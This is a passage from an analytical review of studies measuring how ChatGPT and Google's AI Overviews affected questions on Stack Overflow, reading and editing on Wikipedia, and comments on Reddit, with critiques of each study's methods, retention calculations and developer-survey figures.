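Ibrahim and Zaki argue that drift alone could have produced any of the earlier estimates. They say that no earlier study used a comparison group that AI couldn't easily replace, observed over the same months. This is too strong, because the two mathematics sites were chosen for that reason and their data cover the same weeks as Stack Overflow's. The comparison is still imperfect because they are different websites, so the estimate includes the effects of anything that happened only at Stack Overflow.

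Comparisons with the previous year control for a steady trend, so Ibrahim and Zaki's criticism that they leave any long-running trend uncontrolled is also too broad. If a community loses a steady 18% a year, as the curiosity communities did, the design that Burtch and colleagues used would subtract one year's autumn-to-winter fall from another of the same size, and the estimated effect would be zero. The trend would bias the estimate only if the rate of decline changed.

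Such a change is still possible, and the placebo results show that trends on Reddit varied considerably from year to year. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend that future studies routinely run their regressions at placebo dates. This would be easy for Stack Overflow, because its weekly counts are public and go back to 2008. If placebo dates between 2017 and 2021 often produced losses of 15%, the estimates for ChatGPT would be much weaker evidence of an effect. The preprint's weekly estimates for the 100 weeks before the release and its separate trend for each site only partly substitute for this test.

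The results for the two sites can also both be right. Ibrahim and Zaki limit their conclusions to Reddit and suggest that Stack Overflow's stricter rules may lead people to take a borderline question to a chatbot instead. Most of the informational communities they studied are about law, money, health or repairs, whereas early ChatGPT was particularly good at code. This difference in subject can't be the whole explanation, since Burtch and colleagues found no decline in Reddit's programming communities either. Something about Stack Overflow, perhaps its rules or its lack of conversation, seems to have made it easier to replace.

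Both sets of results also cover the same early months, ending in May 2023. The null result for Reddit doesn't rule out a later effect there, and Stack Overflow continued to decline after its 25% loss.

Drift is also a poor explanation for what happened to Stack Overflow afterwards. The largest average gap that opened between community types on Reddit, with no chatbot involved, was equivalent to one type losing about 26% a year relative to another. Stack Overflow received 109,120 questions in November 2022 and 969 in September 2026. If it had shrunk at that rate, it would still have received about 35,000 in September 2026.

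### Separating AI's effect from the whole decline

There is good evidence that ChatGPT reduced posting on Stack Overflow, though the exact percentage is much less certain. Three teams using different comparison groups found average losses of 10–18% in the first months. The losses grew as more people used ChatGPT and were larger for topics on which it had more training data. No single alternative explanation easily accounts for all of these findings.

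The same evidence suggests that AI explains only part of the decline. Monthly questions had already fallen by almost half before ChatGPT was released. In the six months after its release, weekly posts fell from around 60,000 to around 40,000. If ChatGPT had reduced weekly posts by 25% by then, Stack Overflow would have had about 53,000 without it. On these rounded figures, ChatGPT accounts for about 13,000 of the 20,000 lost weekly posts, and seasonal variation, the older decline and other influences account for the rest.

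No comparable estimate exists for the much larger fall since mid-2023. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose not to extend their analysis because their comparison sites were no longer relatively unaffected by language models. People in Russia and China had gained access to good models, and the models had become better at mathematics. For later months, they gave only the raw count, which was about 30,000 posts a week in May 2024, half as many as two years earlier.

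Attributing most of the later fall to AI therefore depends on a less formal argument. By 2025, questions were 80–89% below any simple continuation of the earlier trend. Chatbots had become far better at programming, and many more people were using them. The other known causes were either long-standing or too small to explain the drop. This argument convincingly explains why the decline became so steep, but it doesn't show what percentage of the fall AI caused.

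Any such percentage would also depend on what counts as an effect of AI. If chatbots draw away people who ask questions, experts have fewer reasons to visit, answers come more slowly, and more people give up on the site, including some who never use a chatbot. The moderators' strike also began as a dispute over AI-written posts. A comparison with a world without ChatGPT would include these indirect effects, which a count of people who switched directly to ChatGPT would leave out.

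## Experiments on Wikipedia's readers and editors

Researchers who study Wikipedia compare parts of it with each other, such as one language edition with another, or articles that a chatbot can imitate with articles that it can't. The study designs used for Stack Overflow are hard to copy because no other encyclopedia is similar enough in size to compare Wikipedia with. Most of the effects they find are smaller than those on Stack Overflow, and some change severalfold depending on what is compared.

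### Twelve languages before and after ChatGPT

*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) tracks page views, visitors, edits and editors in twelve language editions from January 2021 to January 2024. It uses the number of devices in place of visitors, because Wikimedia doesn't publish a visitor count. Most speakers of six of the languages could use ChatGPT, while the other six languages are spoken mainly in countries where it was unavailable for all or most of the period.

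For each language, a regression estimates how far a measure was above or below its expected level after ChatGPT's release. The expected level is based on the day of the week, the week of the year and a linear trend.

| Language | ChatGPT available | Page views | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Yes | +18.3% | +23.7% |
| English | Yes | +7.5% | +5.2% |
| Italian | Yes | +14.8% | +7.4% |
| Swahili | Yes | −8.5% | −9.7% |
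| Swedish | Yes | +10.2% | −0.2% |
| Urdu | Yes | +8.5% | −21.8% |
| Amharic | No | +15.4% | +7.5% |
| Farsi | No | +30.3% | +3.1% |
| Russian | No | −5.6% | −5.4% |
| Tigrinya | No | +12.9% | +12.9% |
| Uzbek | No | +20.0% | −71.3% |
| Vietnamese | No | +20.7% | −10.8% |

Views rose in ten of the twelve languages, whereas posts on Stack Overflow fell. The average rise was about 8% where ChatGPT was available and 15% where it wasn't, and Reeves and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have slowed growth in the first group. The evidence for this is weak. With only six languages in each group and results ranging from −9% to +30%, the gap between the averages is about as large as its standard error. The groups also differ in other ways, since the one without ChatGPT includes some very small editions, where a few bots can change the totals.

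The general rise may be partly an artefact. Lockdowns probably increased reading in early 2021, and a straight line fitted to a series that falls and then levels off will be below the actual figures at the end. The bot filter used at the time also missed some disguised bots, which were counted as people.

For edits, only the Arabic, Urdu, Tigrinya and Uzbek results are statistically significant. The Tigrinya figure may be a copying error, because its coefficient matches the one for page views to four decimal places. The p-value for English edits implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −9% to +21%, which excludes a loss as large as Stack Overflow's 15%, but a fall of 5% could easily have gone undetected. The interval for the number of English editors is about −4% to +13%.

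A simpler comparison of the year before ChatGPT's release with the year after found significantly fewer edits to the Italian, Farsi, Russian and Vietnamese Wikipedias. ChatGPT is an unlikely cause, because most speakers of three of these languages lacked access to it.

### Articles that ChatGPT could imitate

An edition's total views can hold steady even if some articles lose many readers. Suppose an edition receives 1,000 views a day, 200 of them on articles whose facts a chatbot can supply just as well. If the chatbot takes 20% of those views, these articles lose 40 views a day. If views of the other articles grow by 5%, they gain 40, and the total is still 1,000. Without that growth, the total would fall by only 4%, which is too little for a study of twelve noisy series to detect reliably.

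Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, looked at individual articles. They collected the 1,000 most-viewed English articles of every month up to November 2023 and kept the 2,206 created since January 2020. They gave each title to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT of 2023, and asked it for an encyclopedia article. A second model converted both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the researchers scored how closely the two lists matched. They classed articles with above-median scores as similar to ChatGPT's output and the rest as dissimilar.

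The researchers then compared how the two groups changed between the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. Among articles up to six months old, similar ones lost about 29,000 views a month relative to dissimilar ones, with a 95% interval of roughly 15,000 to 43,000. They also received 6.9 fewer edits a month, but the interval for edits runs from 14 fewer to slightly more, so this result is inconclusive. For articles older than about ten months, the estimated effect on edits was close to zero.

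Views of similar articles barely changed, while views of dissimilar articles rose. If ChatGPT caused the gap, it kept similar articles from gaining views too. But something unrelated, such as the news, could instead have drawn readers to the dissimilar articles.

News is a serious possibility because the articles are so new. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, and articles up to six months old in December 2022 or later were created no earlier than June 2022. The training data could have covered a person or film that existed before its article did, but not an event of 2023. Dissimilar articles probably include many about recent events, and their page views depend on how big those events were. Each article counts only while it is new, so most articles observed after ChatGPT's release are also different from those observed before it.

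The study is still better than a comparison of totals for detecting substitution. It would be more convincing if it followed the same older articles for several years, because ChatGPT's training data would cover their subjects and the news would affect the articles less.

### Talk pages and policy pages

In their 2026 study of 25 years of the English edition, Reeves and colleagues looked for a change in the pages where editors coordinate their work. They measured each kind of page relative to the articles, before and after ChatGPT's release:

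| Kind of page | Edits | Editors |
|---|---|---|
| Article talk pages | +11% | −8% |
| Policy pages | −22% | −13% |
| Discussions of policy | −25% | −21% |

Neither measure changed significantly on the pages where editors write to each other. New editors became 44% more active on article talk pages, 53% more active on the talk pages for messages between editors, and 20% less active on policy pages.

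Reeves and colleagues describe these changes as immediate, but their regression can't easily distinguish immediate changes from gradual ones. The published formula gives each kind of page its own average level but gives them all the same trend. A kind of page that had been declining relative to the articles for years would therefore have a lower average after any date than before it.

Since the peak around 2007, policy pages had already lost about 28% of their edits relative to articles, and discussions of policy had lost about half, while article talk pages had gained about 22%. The three estimated effects of ChatGPT's release are in the same directions but smaller. Newcomers' activity on article talk pages had also been rising since early 2022, months before the release. Running the regression at placebo dates would show how much of each drop continues an earlier trend.

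The second half of the analysis avoids this problem by using the change from one month to the next. It tested whether any kind of page began to decline faster after the release and found almost no evidence of this. The one exception was a slightly faster fall in how often editing sessions included messages to other editors, which could be due to chance given the large number of tests. Monthly changes are very noisy, so the analysis could have missed a modest change in slope.

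Policy pages are also an odd place to look for a loss caused by chatbots, because text from language models gave editors a new policy problem to discuss. Reeves and colleagues were surprised that policy work fell relative to work on articles at that time.

### Visits from Google after AI Overviews

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses the gradual spread of AI Overviews from country to country to estimate how many visits Wikipedia lost. The October 2026 version relies on Wikipedia's clickstream, a monthly public file from the Wikimedia Foundation that counts how often readers reached each article from each source, such as a search engine or another article. Search visits are a more direct measure than page views, and disguised bots seem to distort them less.

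The researchers compared 499,927 English articles with their German versions and 530,873 with their French versions. The data run from December 2023 to December 2024, before AI Overviews reached the European Union in March 2025.

After the American launch in May 2024, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones (95% interval about 3–8%) and by 4.82% relative to the French ones (about 2–7%). That is a loss of roughly 100 million visits a month.

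The clickstream doesn't record which country a reader is in, so language is used as a proxy. Only about 40% of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States. If AI Overviews had affected nobody else, an overall loss of about 5% would mean that American readers made 12–14% fewer visits from search. The actual figure is probably lower, because Google extended them to Britain and India in August 2024 and to more than 100 countries in October.

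Wikimedia also leaves counts below 10 out of the file to protect readers' privacy. An article that drops from 12 search visits a month to 8 therefore disappears from the data. The researchers kept only articles with published counts in all five months before the launch. For later months, they filled each gap in the English data with 10 and each gap in the other language with 0, which made a loss in English harder to find. Reversing the two values changed the estimates by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because rarely visited articles contribute little to the total.

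### How far the comparison can be trusted

In the five months before the launch, the researchers found no steady drift between English and either of the other languages, although some individual months differed. A placebo launch in March 2024 produced no significant effect. English was gaining on French before the launch, and if that had continued, the true loss relative to French would be 10–11% rather than 5%.

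The researchers also calculated how far the gap between the languages could have drifted after the launch without undermining the result. The German estimate stays clearly below zero if the monthly drift is at most 40% of the gap's largest monthly change before the launch. For French, the limit is 35%. The researchers consider this robust because the drift could build up over eight months. But if the drift in each of those months had equaled that largest change, neither estimate could be distinguished from zero.

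Another weakness is that the data compare December–April with May–December and include no earlier year, so they can't show how English and German reading normally change with the seasons. If American students have longer summer holidays than German ones, for instance, search visits to English articles would fall further in summer than visits to German articles, even without AI Overviews.

A third comparison suggests that this matters. English search visits fell by 16.5% relative to those of 315,054 matching Japanese articles, three times the fall relative to German or French. The average English article went from 5,836 search visits a month to 4,947, while the average Japanese one went from 926 to 941. This comparison stops in July 2024, before AI Overviews reached Japan. AI Overviews are unlikely to have had three times as much effect in three months in one country as in eight months in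 a growing number of countries. School terms may explain part of the difference, because Japanese schools stay open until late July.

OpenAI also made a better model, GPT-4o, free to use in May 2024. People in Germany and France could use it too, so the release would bias the estimate only if English speakers switched to it faster.

A loss of about 5% is plausible given all this, though the real margin of error is wider than the published intervals. English articles received about 7.5 billion views a month on average over the past decade, so 100 million lost visits are only 1.3% of the total, or somewhat more if some of those readers would have viewed other pages too. AI Overviews as they were in 2024 can't account for much of an 8% fall in human pageviews, but Google has since shown them in more countries.

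### Why the earlier estimate was 15%

In the April 2026 version of their paper, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan reported that AI Overviews had reduced daily traffic to English articles by about 15%. That version used page views instead of search visits, and compared 52,262 English articles with their Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese versions. It covered the 146 days before Google began testing the summaries on 22 March 2024 and the 146 days after. Other researchers still cite the 15% figure, including Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*.

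The 15% depends on a choice between absolute and relative change. These are the average daily views of an article in each period:

| | Before | After | Change in views | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −242 | −17% |
| Other four languages | 153 | 133 | −21 | −14% |

The researchers compared how many daily views the articles lost. English articles lost about 221 more views a day than versions in other languages, or 15% of the 1,458 they started with. This comparison assumes that without AI Overviews an English article would have lost 21 views a day, the same number as a version with about a tenth of its readers. If it would instead have lost the same proportion, 14%, it would have been left with about 1,261 views a day. It had 1,216, which is less than 4% lower.

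Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used absolute numbers because a publisher's advertising income depends on the number of views, and because taking logarithms can reverse the sign of an estimate when the groups differ greatly in size. Those are good reasons to be careful with logarithms, but they don't make it likely that a large edition and a small one would lose the same number of readers. The April version also included two regressions for proportional change, which gave losses of 3.5% and 8.1%.

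The October version uses proportional change throughout, so its 5% is within the range that the April data already supported. The earlier results by subject, a loss of 19.6% for articles on culture and 7.4% for science and technology, are also doubtful because they come from a simpler regression. For all articles together, that regression gives 16.6%, which is the raw fall in English views with nothing subtracted for the other languages.

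### A randomised test of AI Overviews

Google disputes that its summaries take visitors away. According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, Google argues that the summaries make searching easier, which could lead people to search more, and that their links send readers to useful pages. Liz Reid, a Google vice president, tried to reassure publishers about this in 2025. Digiday's *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic* expressed doubt, because Google had made similar promises about earlier changes to search and the numbers often hadn't matched them.

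Visits from search are the number of searches multiplied by the clicks per search, so measuring both can test Google's position. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, did this in a randomised experiment. They paid 1,065 Americans to install a Chrome extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 of them. For another 374, it removed any AI Overview before they could see it and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95% of people in both groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

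Random assignment removes the problem of drift, since the groups differed only by chance before the experiment. Across 70,132 searches, the extension also recorded whether Google had produced a summary, even when it hid it:

| Searches | Clicks per search with summaries shown | Clicks per search with summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google produced a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google produced no summary | 0.63 | 0.66 |

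These figures count clicks on ordinary results, not advertisements. When Google produced a summary, showing it reduced these clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches without one from 54% to 72%. The second row is a placebo test, because the extension had no summary to hide in those searches. The small difference there is not statistically significant. According to PPC Land, the reduction was 39.8% in a June 2026 revision.

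The two groups made about the same number of searches, so extra searches didn't make up for the lost clicks. People who didn't see the summaries were just as satisfied with their searches as those who did. Google could still argue that summaries gradually lead people to use it more, since two weeks is too short to show whether they do. The April draft also doesn't test whether the remaining clicks are more valuable, for example because people stay longer on the pages they open.

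The 38% applies only to searches with a summary, which were about 42% of the total. The figures in the table imply an average loss of about 16% of clicks across all searches. That average depends heavily on what people search for. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches through Google in March and April 2026 and got a summary for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Trending searches are a poor sample of ordinary ones, so the 42% is the better guide to typical use.

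How often readers saw summaries helps to reconcile the experiment with the 5% loss on Wikipedia. Audits cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found summaries on about a fifth of searches in 2025. At that rate, the same effect per search would reduce total clicks by about 7%, and by less in 2024 if summaries were rarer then. Most readers of the English Wikipedia also live outside the United States and had no summaries for some or all of 2024. Summaries have since become more common, so the 2024 estimate is probably too low for 2026.

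The experiment covers all websites together, so Wikipedia could be losing more or less than the average. Almost the entire effect came from summaries at the top of the page, which reduced clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. The results ranked first to third lost the most clicks, and Wikipedia often appears near the top, which makes it more exposed than most sites. But the experiment included only desktop computers, and about three-quarters of Wikipedia's traffic comes from mobile devices.

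Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like version of search, for every query. Those who stayed in the group clicked on far fewer websites. But many others removed the extension or found a way around it, so those who stayed were probably unusually comfortable with AI.

### Why Reddit gained comments

AI Overviews seem to have had the opposite effect on Reddit. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) uses a Google rule that bars sexually explicit content from the summaries. Reddit's adult communities still appear in ordinary search results, so they can serve as a comparison group for the communities that Google also cites in AI Overviews.

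The data cover 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025. After Google extended the summaries to six more countries on 15 August 2024, daily comments in non-adult communities rose by 12.0% relative to adult ones, and the number of commenters rose by 12.4%. The researchers found no clear effect on new posts.

The researchers attribute the rise to the kind of content. A summary can state a fact completely, so the reader doesn't need to open the source. It can't reproduce a long discussion of what living in Paris is like, but it can make people aware that the discussion exists. The researchers used a language model to sort the communities into fact-based and experience-based groups, and the effect on comments was 2.3 times as large in the experience-based group. After Google launched AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions, that advantage disappeared for comments and shrank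 by 59% for the number of commenters.

This result is less secure than that of the browser experiment. AI Overviews had been available to Americans for three months by August 2024, so the "before" period includes some of their effect. Adult communities may also follow their own trends. Ibrahim and Zaki's placebo dates showed that groups of Reddit communities can diverge by 12% in a year without any AI.

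Even if the finding is right, it gives little reason for optimism about Wikipedia, because an encyclopedia consists almost entirely of content that a summary can replace, and Wikipedia's rules exclude personal experience. The finding may be more relevant to Stack Overflow's new opinion-based questions.

### From lost readers to lost editors

It is harder to establish whether Wikipedia will lose editors as it loses readers. Wagner and Jiang (2025) argue in *Death by AI* that it will, because "readership creates authorship". They add that editors see less need for their work as AI spreads, and that the two effects reinforce each other until the content becomes outdated. According to Reeves and colleagues, Wagner and Jiang found a statistically significant relationship between the numbers of readers and contributors. That alone doesn't show how many editors Wikipedia would lose for a given loss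 of readers, or even which causes which, since more editing also produces articles that attract more readers.

The English Wikipedia has lost more than two-thirds of its monthly editors since 2007, although its readership wasn't falling for most of that time. This suggests that other influences on editor numbers can easily outweigh the effect of readership.

Lyu and colleagues provide the only estimates here of both views and edits for the same articles. Similar articles lost 29,000 views and 6.9 edits a month, or one edit for every 4,200 views. If the 100 million search visits lost to AI Overviews each month reduced edits at that rate, the English Wikipedia would lose about 24,000 edits a month, less than 1% of the several million it receives. This figure is very rough, because the estimated loss of edits isn't statistically distinguishable from zero and new articles attract far more editing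 than old ones.

The calculation also leaves out most of the delay between a fall in readership and its effect on editing. The Signpost points out that page views show editors that their work matters, so a fall could discourage existing editors within months. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a natural experiment on the Chinese Wikipedia as evidence that audience size affects how much people contribute. The effect on recruitment is slower, because the readers who stop coming would have become editors only later.

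Nobody seems to have measured how long the second process takes, but an example shows why it could go unnoticed. Suppose an edition has 1,000 regular editors, of whom 20% leave each year and 200 former readers replace them. If readership falls by 5% and recruitment falls with it, only 190 join each year.

| Years after the fall in readers | Regular editors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 990 |
| 3 | 976 |
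| 5 | 966 |
| Eventually | 950 |

After a year, the edition has lost 1% of its editors. The 2024 study of twelve languages couldn't have detected a change that small, because its margin of error for the number of English editors was about plus or minus 8 percentage points. The lack of a fall in editing during 2023 is therefore weak evidence that editing is safe. It is better evidence that existing editors didn't leave suddenly, since that would have shown up sooner.

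Researchers could measure the link between readers and editors more directly with Wikipedia's clickstream data. Some articles lost many more search visits than others after May 2024, and every article's edit history is public. If losing readers reduces the number of new editors, first edits by new accounts should have fallen most on the articles that lost the most search visits. The month when first edits on those articles began falling faster than on others would show how long the effect takes.

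## Who stays and who leaves: contributor records and surveys

A site can run short of contributors because fewer people join or because those who join leave sooner. Stack Overflow and Wikipedia publish a record of who made each contribution, so researchers can follow people over time and tell these two problems apart. The records don't show why someone left or where they now take their questions, so researchers also rely on surveys and on what contributors write about the site.

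### How retention is calculated

Retention is the share of contributors who are still active after a fixed time. To calculate it, a researcher takes everyone who first posted in the same period, known as a cohort, and counts how many are still posting a year later. These figures are for an invented forum:

| Year of first post | New contributors | Still active a year later | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
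| 2021 | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| 2022 | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| 2023 | 300 | 45 | 15% |

As many people joined in 2022 as in 2021, but only half as many stayed. The difference would barely show in a count of active users. Suppose the forum also has 1,500 long-standing contributors, and 120 of them leave each year. The newcomers who stayed from 2021 replace all 120, but those from 2022 replace only 60, so the number of regulars falls by only 4%, to 1,440.

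The retention rate can also mislead on its own. In 2023 it rises to 15%, perhaps because only the keenest people still join, but the number who stay falls to 45.

The one-year wait complicates any comparison of cohorts before and after ChatGPT. Someone who joined Stack Overflow in March 2022 joined before ChatGPT's release but reached the one-year mark after it. A study that counts the whole 2022 cohort as "before" therefore includes some of the effect in its baseline and will underestimate the change.

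Deleted posts can also make retention look higher than it is. A newcomer whose only question is deleted drops out of the public data, and such people rarely return to the site. If Stack Overflow deletes a larger share of recent questions than of old ones, this will inflate measured retention more for recent cohorts than for earlier ones.

*Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* describes low retention on Stack Overflow as a problem that existed before ChatGPT, so the relevant measure is how much retention has changed since ChatGPT's release.

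### Newcomers on seven Stack Exchange sites

Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University measured one-year retention from 2016 to 2025 on seven Stack Exchange sites, not including Stack Overflow. According to SmarterArticles, they grouped the sites by how easily a machine could produce the knowledge and how easily a user could check it. All seven sites have the same reputation system and moderation tools, which rules out some other explanations for differences between them.

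| Sites | Newcomer retention before generative AI | After | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence, Data Science | 11.5% | 6.0% | −5.5 | −47% |
| Statistics, Physics, Chemistry | 12.7% | 9.7% | −3.0 | −24% |
| Cooking, Travel | 6.9% | 5.1% | −1.8 | −26% |

Retention fell by nearly half only on the two sites with the most code. The researchers describe a gradient, in which retention fell further on sites whose knowledge was easier to reproduce. This pattern holds in percentage points, but in relative terms retention fell slightly more on Cooking and Travel than on the science sites. The evidence therefore better supports a difference between the two coding sites and the other five than a steady gradient.

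AI probably didn't cause all of the near-halving in retention on the coding sites either. If retention there had fallen by the same proportion as on Cooking and Travel, it would have been 8.5%. The actual figure was 6.0%, which is 29% lower. This estimate assumes that AI had no effect on Cooking and Travel, but people do ask chatbots for recipes and itineraries, so the true effect could be larger.

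Du and colleagues also ran placebo tests using earlier years, the same check that was revealing for Reddit. But two coding sites are a small sample, and one of them is about AI. ChatGPT made that site's subject far more popular and may have attracted people who had a single question about chatbots and no reason to return. Retention would then fall even if nobody had asked a chatbot instead of the site.

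The share of askers who were posting for the first time fell by similar amounts in all three groups. The researchers conclude that AI "shapes who returns more than who first arrives". But a share doesn't show how many newcomers arrived. Suppose two sites each begin with 1,000 askers, and the first-time share falls from 60% to 50% on both. If one site shrinks to 200 askers and the other to 600, the number of first-time askers falls from 600 to 100 on the first site and from 600 to 300 on the second.

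The real contrast is similar to the one in this example, with activity down about 80% from its 2020 peak on the coding sites and about 40% on Cooking and Travel. AI could therefore have reduced arrivals as well. According to the paper, the core of the coding sites is shrinking because "newcomers no longer arrive at the rate needed to replenish it".

Committed users seem to have stayed. Among people with at least ten recorded interactions on the coding sites, retention went from 57.7% to 54.1%, a change that wasn't statistically significant. Among those with only one or two, it went from 9.5% to 6.2%, a statistically significant drop.

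In percentage points, though, retention fell slightly more among regulars (3.6) than among occasional users (3.3). The regulars' relative fall was much smaller, at 6% against 35%, but the study can't rule out a modest rise in departures among them. People also have to stay for a while to reach ten interactions. If fewer now reach ten, those who do may be unusually committed, which would keep the group's retention up.

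On the coding sites, the network of who answers whom also split more strongly into separate clusters, which Du and colleagues call "structural closure". This may mean that regulars now mostly talk to each other, but an 80% fall in activity could have produced some of the clustering without any change in how people behave, because networks with few links tend to break into clusters. Cooking and Travel kept their structure, but their activity had fallen only half as much.

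The median wait for a first answer rose by two to five hours in all three groups. The wait grew even where the network's structure barely changed, so closure is unlikely to be the main cause.

### Experienced contributors on Stack Overflow

Kenny Ching, a researcher at the University of Auckland, found that Stack Overflow's experienced, high-reputation contributors began leaving faster after generative AI became widely available in 2022. Ching analysed 24,304 contributors over 17 months, according to Infrastructure News' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar*. People with less reputation tended to leave first, but their departures didn't speed up in the same way, so the gap steadily closed.

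A group's departure rate can rise sharply and still be low. Suppose 6% of less established contributors leave every month, while the monthly figure for experts rises from 1% to 4%. The experts' rate has quadrupled, but they are still less likely to leave. Ching says that the people most likely to withdraw are often knowledgeable and capable. The findings support this if it refers to the increase in departures, but less established contributors still tended to leave first.

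Even a small rise in departures among experts could do a lot of damage, because one expert may answer hundreds of questions while most newcomers answer none.

Ching's explanation is "signal compression". A good answer used to be evidence that its author knew the subject. Now that a chatbot can write something similar, the answer is weaker evidence, so its author gets less recognition for the same effort. The loss is greatest for people who have invested the most in their expertise.

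Some independent evidence suggests that contributors care about standing out. *Unraveling the Impact*, a study of Stack Overflow's restriction on ChatGPT answers, found in an experiment with 440 participants that contributors did more to signal their knowledge when AI-generated content was restricted. On the site itself, answers received more upvotes after the restriction. These findings don't show that contributors leave when they can't stand out.

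Departure records alone can't confirm the explanation. Experts may also have left because there were fewer interesting questions, because AI made their own work more rewarding, or because they objected to the company's policies. The restriction on ChatGPT answers should have protected the value of a human answer, at least where moderators could enforce it. A better test would be to examine topics where the number of questions per expert did not fall. If experts left those topics too, a shortage of questions couldn't be why they left.

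A 17-month window also makes departures hard to identify. Someone who last posted in month 15 has been silent for only two months when the data end, and may be busy. If a researcher dates each departure from the person's last post, such pauses look like departures and the departure rate seems to rise towards the end of the window. Comparing two groups removes only part of this error, because frequent and occasional posters pause for different lengths of time.

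Stack Overflow's volunteer moderators restricted ChatGPT-generated posts within days of ChatGPT's release, so a simple before-and-after count of newcomers combines the effects of the release and the restriction. *Unraveling the Impact* suggests that first-time contributors decreased after the restriction.

Stack Overflow has tried to give contributors more recognition. In its October 2026 post, quoted by Slashdot, it says it has brought back Developer Story, a feature that lets developers display their expertise and contributions. If Ching is right, this addresses the right problem, but it will help only if employers and other developers believe that contributors wrote their answers themselves.

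### Whether the two studies conflict

The experts in Ching's study left faster, while the regulars in the study by Du and colleagues mostly stayed. These results are compatible because they describe different people on different sites. A user can reach ten interactions in a few weeks, but earning a high reputation on Stack Overflow usually takes years of well-received answers. The seven smaller sites also had fewer programming questions to lose than Stack Overflow did.

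The studies also use different measures, but one can convert between them. If people leave at a steady rate, one-year retention of 57.7% means that about 4.5% leave each month, and 54.1% means about 5.0%. The statistically insignificant change among regulars on the coding sites would therefore be a rise of about a tenth in their monthly departure rate. Du and colleagues' result is consistent with a modest rise like the one Ching found, but not with a large one on those sites.

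In both studies, people with little history on a site were the quickest to leave. Earlier work on Stack Overflow differs on who cut back most after ChatGPT's release. Burtch and colleagues found that participation fell mainly among newer users, but in the comparison of Stack Overflow with four other sites, posting fell by similar amounts among experienced and inexperienced users.

Part of this disagreement may come from counting posts instead of people. If an expert goes from 20 answers a month to 10, posting falls by half but nobody has left. If two beginners each ask one question and only one returns to ask another, posting also falls by half, but the site has lost a person. The first loss is easier to reverse because the expert still visits.

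### Wikipedia's editors

The 69% fall in monthly article editors on the English Wikipedia began 15 years before ChatGPT's release, and the study of twelve languages found no clear drop in the year after it. AI may still slow the arrival of new editors or speed up departures, but the long decline alone is not evidence of either.

The usual count of active editors is also a poor way to spot a loss of newcomers. Wikimedia's statistics generally define an active editor as someone who makes at least five edits in a month. A newcomer who corrects two spelling mistakes and never returns isn't counted, so losing such people wouldn't change the total. Someone who goes from six edits a month to four drops out of the count but is still contributing. Tracking newcomers requires counting first-time editors separately and checking how many of them return.

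A change in how Wikipedia identifies unregistered editors also complicates counts of them. Wikipedia used to identify them by IP address. In late 2025, Wikimedia began giving them temporary accounts on the English edition. A cookie links each account to the editor's browser for up to 90 days.

This is an instrument change, and it can move the count in either direction:

| Who is editing without an account | Old count, by network address | New count, by temporary account |
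|---|---|---|
| Three people who share one home connection | 1 | 3 |
| One person whose address changes four times | 5 | 1 |
| One person who uses a phone and a laptop at home | 1 | 2 |

A rise or fall in unregistered editors between 2025 and 2026 therefore may not reflect a real change in how many people edit without registering. Temporary accounts also make it impossible to measure one-year retention for these editors, because someone who edits in January and again in June appears under two names. Network addresses were hardly better, since many change within a year.

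The change could also inflate the count of registered newcomers. A query that treats everyone who edits from an account as registered would now include people on temporary accounts, and would show a surge of new editors when the system changed.

### Stack Overflow's survey of developers

Surveys can reach people who read Stack Overflow but never post, and ask them why they visit less often. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of respondents visit less for simple questions and 16% visit more to check the sources of AI answers, a smaller share than in 2025. The groups can overlap, since the same person may skip the site for a syntax reminder but open it to check a chatbot's claim.

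The 64% is a share of people, not visits, so someone who comes once a week instead of twice counts the same as someone who has stopped coming for simple questions. The figure also doesn't measure how many people have stopped posting, because most visits to Stack Overflow were always for reading old answers.

The respondents aren't a random sample of developers. People choose to take part, and the company promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). People who have abandoned the site are less likely to hear of the survey, so 64% is probably too low an estimate for all developers. Suppose 40 of every 100 developers who once used the site for simple questions have left entirely, and the survey reaches only the other 60. If 64% of those 60 visit less, the true figure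 for all 100 is 78%.

Stack Overflow's Developer Survey received more than 49,000 responses in 2025, according to the company's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), but only 30,903 in 2026, a drop of more than a third. Falling traffic may be one reason, and the survey's growth from 62 questions to 103 may be another. Many people who started the survey skipped questions, and only 16,664 answered the one about where they look for answers.

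Comparisons between years are even less reliable because the company has changed its questions. From 2023 to 2025, it asked whether people used AI tools in their "development process". In 2026, it asked about AI tools or agents in their "role at work", and respondents ticked the kinds they used. Our World in Data also had to change its definition of a professional developer, because the 2026 survey no longer asked whether people were developers by profession. Any change in reported AI use between 2025 and 2026 may therefore be partly due to the new wording.

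The question about trust is the clearest example. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents have some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". These were the main options in 2026:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
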